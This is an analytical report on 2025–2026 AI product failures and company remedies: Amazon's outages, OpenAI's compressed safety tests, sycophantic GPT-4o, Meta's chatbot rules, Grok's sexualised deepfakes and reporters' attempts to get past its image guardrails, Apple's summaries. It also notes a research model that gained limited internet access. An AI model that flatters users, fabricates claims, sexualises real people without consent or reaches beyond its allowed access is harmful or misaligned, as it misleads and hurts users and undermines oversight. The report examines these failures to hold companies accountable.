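In early March 2026, Amazon's online shop failed several times within a week. On 2 March it showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders as a result. On 5 March, customers could not complete purchases, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders because of that outage, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

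Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the systems behind Amazon's shop, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. It listed new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as one contributing factor. The note did not identify the incidents.

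*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Only the incident records could show whether managers wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or somebody checked the claim and found it wrong.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems should not have let one team's mistake spread so far. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

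The note and Amazon's reply may both be accurate, since the reply covered outages in a single week and the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The phrase "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because an engineer acted on false advice that an AI tool had taken from an old wiki page. Google's overview about eating rocks similarly repeated a bad page. An engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed how old the page was.

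The accounts of the remedy contradict each other more plainly. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune that no such sign-off was required.

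According to NDTV's summary of documents obtained by Business Insider, Amazon set a broader rule as part of a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If the rule covers all code, whether or not AI helped write it, Amazon's denial is literally correct, but its engineers still face more checks than before.

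Job cuts are another possible explanation for the outages. Amazon eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day as a result, which Amazon disputes. James Gosling, the creator of the Java programming language, also pointed to layoffs in teams that the infrastructure depended on, according to The Register. The cuts and the push to use AI happened over the same months, so their effects cannot be separated by timing.

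They may also have made each other worse. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, points out that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticizes Amazon, but this point does not depend on his opinion of the company.

These customers were harmed by AI-assisted work rather than by an AI's answers, since neither Cost Explorer nor the shop is an AI feature. The outages still matter for AI products because AI companies use the same kind of tool to build them. By March 2026, Claude Code was generating around 80% of Anthropic's code.

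### Deadlines set by rivals

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Eight people, either staff or outside testers, had "just days" to evaluate new models when they would normally have expected several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the new pace "reckless". The Financial Times's sources blamed the hurry on competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

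The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes another objection, that some tests used checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through development), so the released model could differ from the one that passed. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

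Outside evidence partly supports the testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. According to The Decoder, it had three weeks with OpenAI's o3, much longer than "just days". METR still considered this "a relatively short time" and thought more effort would have brought out better performance, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

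The number of days spent testing is a crude measure of thoroughness, because an automated test can cover in hours what took people weeks. The dispute was also largely about tests for dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Longer tests of that kind would not have caught false answers to ordinary questions.

Before releasing o3, OpenAI tested it on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and found a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%, because it made more claims overall. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o3 attempted about 92% of them and was right in 64% of those attempts, while o1 attempted about 63% and was right in 75%. A user who believed every answer would have been misled more often by o3. OpenAI found this fault in time and released the model anyway, so a later deadline would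 have helped only if someone had treated the result as a reason to wait.

OpenAI has since given at least one outside tester better access. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026), so the complaint about old checkpoints did not apply. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication.

Competition did not ease after the spring of 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a message that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent to all employees that October. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the company's internal chat described the message, so there is little reason to doubt it. It shows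 that OpenAI's managers felt pressed by rivals, but not that they shortened any particular test in response.

### Success measured by use

In his message, Turley complained that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He also linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval. They said that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important metric. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew for sycophancy had stood out in its A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

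OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is a fair defence for most products and users, but OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, had found that the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more, but a company that measures success by daily users would count them as successes in either case.

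Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked adoption closely. TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* reports that an internal memo of November 2025 steered developers towards Amazon's own tool, Kiro, by ruling out support for additional outside tools.

Some staff responded by inflating their recorded AI use. Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard ranked employees by how many tokens they used, a token being a unit of text that a model processes. Several people told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one after managers complained that they were not using AI enough. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Amazon had told employees that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but some suspected that managers looked at them anyway.

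According to Mediaweek, an Amazon spokesperson said a group of employees had built KiroRank to show how AI can speed up work, and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". Amazon has now closed it. In Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Treadwell credits KiroRank's creators with "good intentions" but acknowledges that it raised Amazon's costs.

Meta had a similar leaderboard covering roughly 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) cites an engineering manager there who said that token use had become one of the data points in performance reviews, though high use alone counted neither for nor against anyone. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defends heavy use and said it had made his best engineer five to ten times as productive.

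A weekly-use target is easy to meet without harming anyone, since looking up one command would count. But the target does not measure results, so a developer who used AI to write extra tests and one who let an agent act unchecked on a live system would count equally towards the 80%. None of the published documents connects the target to the engineers behind the December interruption or the March outages, so it is evidence of pressure to adopt AI but only a possible cause of the failures.

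### Testers who could not stop a launch

The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a warning that did not stop a release. Staff told the New York Times that the testers who were uneasy about the update belonged to the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, and had opened an internal chat channel about sycophancy. OpenAI's own account describes a less specific warning, in which the testers did not name sycophancy as the problem.

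Warnings like this usually come to light after a failure, because journalists do not look for testers who worried about a launch that went well. If the team felt uneasy about most updates, its unease about this one proves little. A company could check whether testers' objections predict faults by recording all of them before release and later comparing them with the faults that users found.

Meta has reduced human review of new features. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, which check whether a new feature could harm users. A product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to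 young people. The change removes a person who could have delayed a launch. How many faults get through as a result depends on how good the software is and how candidly product teams answer, and neither is public.

The people who rate Google's AI answers have even less influence. In September 2025, The Guardian reported on contract workers who score the output of Gemini and AI Overviews. One said the time allowed for each task had been cut from 30 minutes to 15, during which she had to read, check and rate around 500 words. Journalists in the European Broadcasting Union's audit sometimes needed several hours to check one answer, so a 15-minute rating will miss many subtle errors. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many data points and do not directly affect its models. This limits the damage one hurried rating can do, but it also suggests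 that a rater who spots a dangerous answer can do little about it.

### Risks with no clear owner

A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was hard to find inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised". The employee also could not tell who was working on the procedures. OpenAI's spokesperson named a person who was "functionally heading up all of the governance work" and referred Obsolete to the company's updated policy on severe risks. The complaint comes from one anonymous former employee, so it is unclear how many colleagues were equally unsure.

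The evidence about users in distress is stronger. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet in early 2025 the team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Individual employees had recognised the risk, but apparently nobody had the job of measuring it in the live product. OpenAI has since started searching for such conversations.

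An internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to generate false medical information, according to Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that the 200-page document defined acceptable answers, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

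Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist. Each may have assumed that someone else had looked closely at the worst passages, or all of them may have read the passages and agreed. Better testing would not have helped, because a chatbot that flirted with a child would have passed any test based on those rules. This shows a limit of defining quality-control failures by a company's own rules, since such a reply did not count as a failure until Meta changed its standard.

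Orosz and Quinn differ on who is to blame when an AI agent makes a mistake at Amazon. Orosz holds the engineer responsible, just as if the engineer had deleted two lines of code and crashed a server, but he adds that engineers are still learning what agents can do and that companies push them to use agents as much as possible. Quinn accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI's reputation. Even an engineer who is responsible for a mistake may not be the only person who could have prevented it. According to Amazon, the AI-related incident in March also depended on an outdated wiki and a system that let one error spread, and maintaining those was presumably someone else's job.

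### Slow failures and fast successes

A company can take its time and still miss a fault. Claude Code's length limit passed several weeks of tests, and Anthropic noticed the harm only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. More weeks of the original tests would probably have found nothing, because the problem was weak evaluation. Neither haste nor weak evaluation caused the problems with Meta's rules.

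Orosz reports that Anthropic built Claude Cowork, a tool that works with office documents, in ten days, and that it was good enough to alarm Microsoft's Office division. But Anthropic also had a bug on Claude's home page that erased the first words paying customers typed, which it fixed three days after Orosz complained in public. He thinks releasing early and fixing problems later makes business sense for Anthropic because it keeps the company months ahead of competitors.

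That reasoning works when the fault is visible and the user can retype a sentence. It is much weaker for health advice or a conversation with a suicidal teenager, where a fix three days later may be too late.

### How to measure what haste adds

The leaked documents count failures without giving the number of releases or changes that went well, so they cannot show how much risk haste or AI-assisted coding adds. Amazon's remark that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" in its outages illustrates the problem. Suppose AI helps with a share s of all changes, and an AI-assisted change is r times as likely as any other to cause an outage. The expected share of outages that involve AI is then

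sr / (sr + 1 − s)

If AI helps with half of all changes, it will be involved in half of the outages even if it adds no risk, and in two-thirds if it doubles the risk. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in the bad week of March, and Amazon says that AI tools played a part in one. On that assumption, the chance of AI being involved in at most one of four incidents is 31% if it adds no risk and 11% if it doubles the risk. The result is slightly better evidence for no added risk than for doubled risk, but four incidents are far too few to settle the question. Amazon could answer it from its own records by comparing outages per thousand changes made with and without AI, on the same systems and for changes of similar size.

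The effect of haste is harder to measure because companies are most likely to rush large new features that answer a rival's, and large features have more faults anyway. For a somewhat fairer comparison, researchers could use a fixed date, such as an annual developer conference, and compare updates that happened to be nearly ready just before it with similar updates from quieter months.

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a company gave randomly chosen finished updates an extra week of testing, then compared how many serious faults users found in those updates and in the others. If 10% of updates normally had a serious fault and the extra week halved that rate, the company would need about 430 updates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That number is out of the question for major models, but feasible for changes to prompts and settings if a company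 makes enough of them. A third group could get a broader set of tests but no extra time, which would separate the effects of haste from those of weak evaluation. Judging by Claude Code's length limit, the broader tests might well prevent more faults than the extra week.

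## Whether the fixes worked

Broader tests help only with the next release. Once a fault has reached users, a company can also change the output, how the product presents it, or the product itself, and outsiders can start examining what the company does. Each remedy leaves something unchanged, where the fault can recur.

| What changes | Examples | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Google switches off the summary for certain searches; xAI blocks certain image requests | The model, which may show the same fault when someone asks differently |
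| The presentation | Apple adds a warning and asks users to opt in | The text of a false summary |
| The product | Google withdraws its Earth image tool; Apple removes news summaries and later relaunches them | The company's other products that use similar models |
| The release process | Anthropic runs a broad set of tests on every change to a system prompt | Faults already in released products |
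| Outside scrutiny | Assessors or auditors examine a company's safeguards | Everything, until the company acts on their findings |

Journalists have done most of the retesting, usually with fewer than a hundred requests. A test of that size can show that a fix failed, but not that it worked. By the rule of three, even 100 answers without a fault are compatible with a fault rate as high as 3%.

### Google's blocked liver searches

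After the Guardian reported in January 2026 that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading ranges for liver tests, Google removed the summaries from searches such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The removal covered only specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust pointed out that a search for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced a summary with the same problem.

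The block may have widened soon afterwards. Storyboard18 reports that several hours after the Guardian's follow-up article, none of the reworded searches produced an overview. Gizmodo found that the original searches still had no overview two days after the article. Google might have added the reworded searches to its list once the newspaper had published them, or the overviews might have failed to appear by chance, since Google does not show one for every search. If each reworded search produces an overview half the time, four of them will all fail to produce one one time in sixteen.

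A list of phrases cannot cover every way people can ask for the same fact. Four openings ("what is", "what's", "tell me" or nothing), four adjectives ("normal", "healthy", "typical", "reference"), three nouns ("range", "values", "levels") and six names for the tests make 4 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 288 searches, not counting misspellings or other languages.

Blocking two of the 288 queries could still help a lot if they are the most popular ones. But if they account for, say, 40% of such searches, the other 60% still return the faulty summary. A list of blocked queries is least likely to catch searches in which patients type their own results, and these patients are probably the ones most likely to act on the answer.

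Google could instead use a classifier, a program that sorts searches by topic whatever their wording. But liver questions are rare, so even an accurate classifier could mostly block summaries on other topics. Suppose liver questions make up one search in 100,000, and the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. In ten million searches, it would correctly block 95 summaries and wrongly block about 10,000. That may be acceptable for a dangerous topic, since people who lose the summary still see the ordinary results.

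Some guardrails do respond to meaning. Modi (2026) describes an earlier test in which the chatbot Claude 2 refused every request for health disinformation, including disguised ones. However, a request for disinformation is suspicious in itself, unlike a question about liver tests. To block questions like the latter, a company has to know in advance which innocent questions its model answers badly.

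Blocking the summary also does not change the model. Storyboard18 notes that Google still offered to answer the liver questions in AI Mode, so a user could get an AI-written answer with one more click. With a real fix, the answer would explain that the ranges depend on age and sex.

Google does not comment on individual removals, but says it makes "broad improvements" and acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Nobody appears to have published a systematic retest of health searches that would show whether those improvements affected the answers to the liver questions.

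*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of AI Overviews in general, in which one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources. Oumi found that 56% of correct answers in February lacked full support, but it counted whole answers rather than individual claims. If each claim has an 8 in 9 chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with seven claims lacks full support 1 − (8/9)⁷ ≈ 56% of the time, which happens to match Oumi's figure. The two results are therefore compatible with no improvement, although they come from different kinds of search.

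### Grok's image limits

xAI tightened Grok's image limits in two steps, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 8 January 2026 it blocked sexualised pictures of identifiable people from the @Grok account, which answers users in public threads on X, and limited that account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block to the private chatbot inside X and to the separate Grok app and website.

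X announced publicly that it had stopped "the Grok account" from undressing real people in edited photographs, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). This was narrower than a promise about Grok as a whole, but a reader could easily have taken it as one.

The surge in public images subsided. The Canadian report cites the nonprofit AI Forensics, which found people in minimal attire in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December, and in close to 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. Since most of the drop came before the second step, the limits on the public account probably caused much of it, though some users may have stopped requesting such images because of the outcry.

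Results differed in private use. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the most careful retest, in which nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person pictured had not consented.

| Test dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
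|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The fall from 82% to 67% might be due to chance. If nothing had changed between the two rounds, samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer questions about whether they had altered Grok in between.

The count of 24 failed requests also overstates how often the guardrail worked, because Grok called only seven of them inappropriate. For others, it gave no reply, showed a generic error message or drew somebody else. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request, so refusing them was technically possible.

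The nine Reuters reporters did not ask for full nudity, and they were trying to provoke a fault, so they are not typical users. Even so, a guardrail that fails on two-thirds of requests describing a lack of consent offers little protection. The result is also hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to the Canadian regulator that it had extended its block to every version of Grok two weeks earlier.

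A smaller test suggests that Grok's limits may have depended on the sex of the person pictured. A reporter from The Verge asked Grok to undress him in photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok complied for free in the app, on the website and inside X. The test involved only one man, but the result is consistent with a company blocking only the cases that made headlines.

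Desmarais (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content examined in a think tank's mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. This does not necessarily contradict the improvement on X, because Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult material, and nudity alone does not mean that a picture showed a real person or broke the rules. The share of sexual content also depends heavily on which version of Grok the sample comes from. Neither analysis measured how often Grok refused a prohibited request.

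The problem persisted for months. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a Wired investigation that found such images among the public creations of Grok's image generator. Some of them could have predated the limits, but Social Media Today reports that Grok was also still generating new ones at users' request. xAI removed the links Wired had found, but like blocking a phrase, this deals only with the examples somebody has reported.

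In March, X told the Canadian regulator that its actions had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The regulator objected that X had not disclosed the number it started from. If that number had matched the campaign group's estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days, halving it would have left about 136,000 a day.

A count of violations has a further weakness as a test of a guardrail:

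violations = prohibited requests × share of those requests that succeed

The paywall and the outcry could have halved the number of requests while the guardrail kept failing on the same share of them. To judge the guardrail, the regulator would need to know that share. xAI provided no figures on how well its measures worked in the separate app and website.

By June, xAI had added further safeguards, including better detection of requests to alter clothing and of pictures of minors. The Privacy Commissioner called this encouraging but concluded that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked, and left the complaint unresolved. The commissioner had also recommended switching off the image generator until the companies could show this, but xAI refused.

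### Apple's relaunched news summaries

Apple paused its faulty summaries of news notifications in January 2025. Silicon Republic reported at the time that Apple had promised several changes for their return. Summaries would appear in italics, a notice would say that the feature was unfinished and could make mistakes, and users would be able to turn it off for a single app from the lock screen.

News summaries came back that July in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's next operating system, and reached the public in September. Users now choose whether to receive them, and those who choose to receive them see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* adds that they can report concerns to Apple. News and entertainment is the only category with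 such a warning, according to AppleInsider.

A second label, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", now appears under each news summary. It partly addresses the BBC's complaint, because readers can see that the BBC did not write the summary. The label does not make the summaries more accurate, and the experiments with warning banners on flattering chatbots give little reason to expect that people will discount what they read. Requiring users to opt in may help more, because it keeps the summaries away from anyone who never wanted them.

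Apple has said little about what it changed in the model. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still found odd and confusing examples in the test version. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* was more positive. The reviewer had noticed about one wrong summary a week across all his apps in the old version and could not recall any in the new one. He had also found no reports of new controversies.

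If errors still reached him at the old rate of one a week, the chance of four weeks without one would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But he was relying on memory, and readers notice a false summary only if they open the original or already know the story. The drop in press reports is even weaker evidence, because reporters may have lost interest and the new label makes it harder to blame the BBC for a false headline.

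The most detailed study of Apple's summaries since then, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), measured bias in the model that Apple installs on its devices. Researchers wrote 200 news stories, made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of white characters, 64% of black ones, 86% of Hispanic ones and 89% of Asian ones, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

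In another part of the study, the researchers wrote 900 short texts about two people without specifying which of them a statement applied to. A correct summary would keep the ambiguity. In 15% of cases the model assigned the statement to one person, and 72% of these fabrications fitted a stereotype. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive for something, and the summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

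Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, invented an association in 6% of the same cases, and 59% of those inventions fitted a stereotype. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives stereotyped inventions in about 11% of the texts for Apple's model and about 3.5% for Google's. Apple's errors are therefore hard to attribute to the small size of a model that has to run on a phone.

The researchers wrote deliberately ambiguous texts and used developer tools, as AppleInsider stresses, so their results are not error rates for real notifications. Most messages are clearer, and the lock-screen summaries may use extra instructions that the developer tools lack.

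The study also included 200 real BBC headlines, but only to compare how the summaries named men and women. Nobody seems to have used the same access to count how many headlines the model gets wrong, which would test the relaunch much more directly. Someone could run a few thousand old headlines through the model and have two people mark every summary that changes the meaning.

Apple's pause never covered personal messages, e-mails or work chats. An invented test result in the summary of a colleague's message could do more damage than a false darts score, and private messages have no publisher like the BBC to complain about errors.

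When a company permanently withdraws a feature, there is no relaunched version to evaluate. Amazon's inaccurate video recap of *Fallout*, for example, can no longer mislead viewers because Amazon has deleted it. But withdrawing one feature does not remove the same ability from the company's other products. Somebody had apparently used Google's AI to fake a satellite picture of a damaged base before Google built an image generator into Google Earth, so closing that tool removed only the easiest way to make such fakes.

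### Promised checks and the next incident

Promises about testing are harder to verify because outsiders do not see the tests. They can still examine later failures and ask whether the promised check would have caught the original fault.

xAI's record is the worst on the first measure. In May 2025 it promised stricter review of changes to Grok's prompt and constant monitoring. Less than eight weeks later an update revived old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler in public for hours. Neither promise prevented the image scandal that winter either, since it involved a different feature.

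The Canadian investigation shows that companies can review a product's risks and still miss the danger. X had written a privacy impact assessment for the image model that Grok received in December 2024, but did not update it for the more capable model of July 2025 until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI's own assessment considered sexual exploitation but rated the periodic production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, although the account posted its results publicly, which made the harm much worse. xAI argued that the account only gave people another way to reach an existing service.

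Anthropic's record is mixed. After its server faults in the summer of 2025, it promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints, but in spring 2026 its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were reporting. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which apparent declines in a model's quality often come from the software and servers around it. Tests of the model alone will not catch problems with those causes.

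Anthropic found the later faults somewhat faster. The routing fault of 2025 lasted 30 days, the caching bug 15 and the length limit 4. Three faults are too few to establish a trend, particularly since Anthropic discovered the last one while looking for the others.

The measures Anthropic promised in April 2026 are better suited to the faults that prompted them. Anthropic now runs broad evaluations on every prompt change. Evaluations of this kind revealed the 3% drop from the length limit, so they would probably have prevented it. The caching bug would have been harder to catch. Anthropic promised that more staff would use the public version of Claude Code, but even in that version a display experiment had hidden the bug in most sessions. The improved code reviewer looks more useful, since it found the bug when Anthropic gave it the old code.

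OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over problems with a model's personality. GPT-5.1, released six months later, had a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew in later models before anyone found the cause. A test for flattery, the earlier fault, could not have detected it. The episode suggests that OpenAI was better prepared for a repeat of that fault than for a new one, although a harmless verbal tic is a poor reason to delay a release.

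Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's promise about sycophancy affected what it released. In a message to staff in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT complained that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, so the company had shipped a model that people apparently liked less. But the message also pointed staff to a goal of raising daily use, which makes it tempting to bring the flattery back.

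Amazon has published no results from its own remedy, which was more human approval of code changes.

OpenAI has since introduced a more formal release process. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. The new process is mainly a response to severe risks like the one in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

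The stage in which employees use the model could also expose everyday faults, if they do ordinary work with it and someone records what annoys them. But a review of the model cannot cover changes the company makes afterwards. Each of the three faults in Claude Code came from a setting, ordinary code or a line in the prompt, and the underlying models were already public. OpenAI would need a similar review of such changes to prevent faults like Anthropic's. The new process is too recent for later incidents to show whether it works.

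### Outside assessors and auditors

In autumn 2026 both companies gave outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The company compared the METR employees to bank examiners who work inside the bank.

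A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

This is a clear improvement on giving testers an unfinished model a week before release. People inside the company can see which warnings managers overruled, which a post-mortem may omit. But these organisations mostly study dangerous abilities, deception and the inner workings of models, so they are unlikely to check for wrong dates or bad dietary advice unless somebody adds that to their scope.

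Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX owns xAI, the company behind Grok, so the agreement covers xAI too. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, whose products produced the false news alerts, the *Fallout* recap and the invented football match respectively, are not part of the agreement.

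The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. How much the audits help ordinary users will depend largely on those standards. An auditor who checks that Google has a procedure for severe risks could give it a good report even if its search summaries still misstate the normal ranges for liver tests.

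Canada's arrangement with xAI comes closer to an audit of an everyday product. xAI refused to suspend its image generator, but the companies accepted a recommendation for yearly audits by an independent third party. The audits are to cover all three versions of Grok and include statistics on how well the safeguards work. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* also mentions quarterly reports. The commissioner cannot force X to comply, so the arrangement depends on the companies' cooperation.

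Ofcom, Britain's regulator, can impose fines, but its Grok investigation has been slow. It was still issuing updates in October, nine months after opening the case (Ofcom, 2026). By then X had also sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content. Regular figures on AI features would be useful too, because a later update may undo a fix.

Nothing comparable exists for health answers. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when an AI's medical guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the company, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. He recommends making the harm observable, either through voluntary action by the companies or through regulation. For the liver searches, Google could start by disclosing how many people saw the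 faulty ranges and how often reworded searches still produce them, since outsiders can only test one search at a time.
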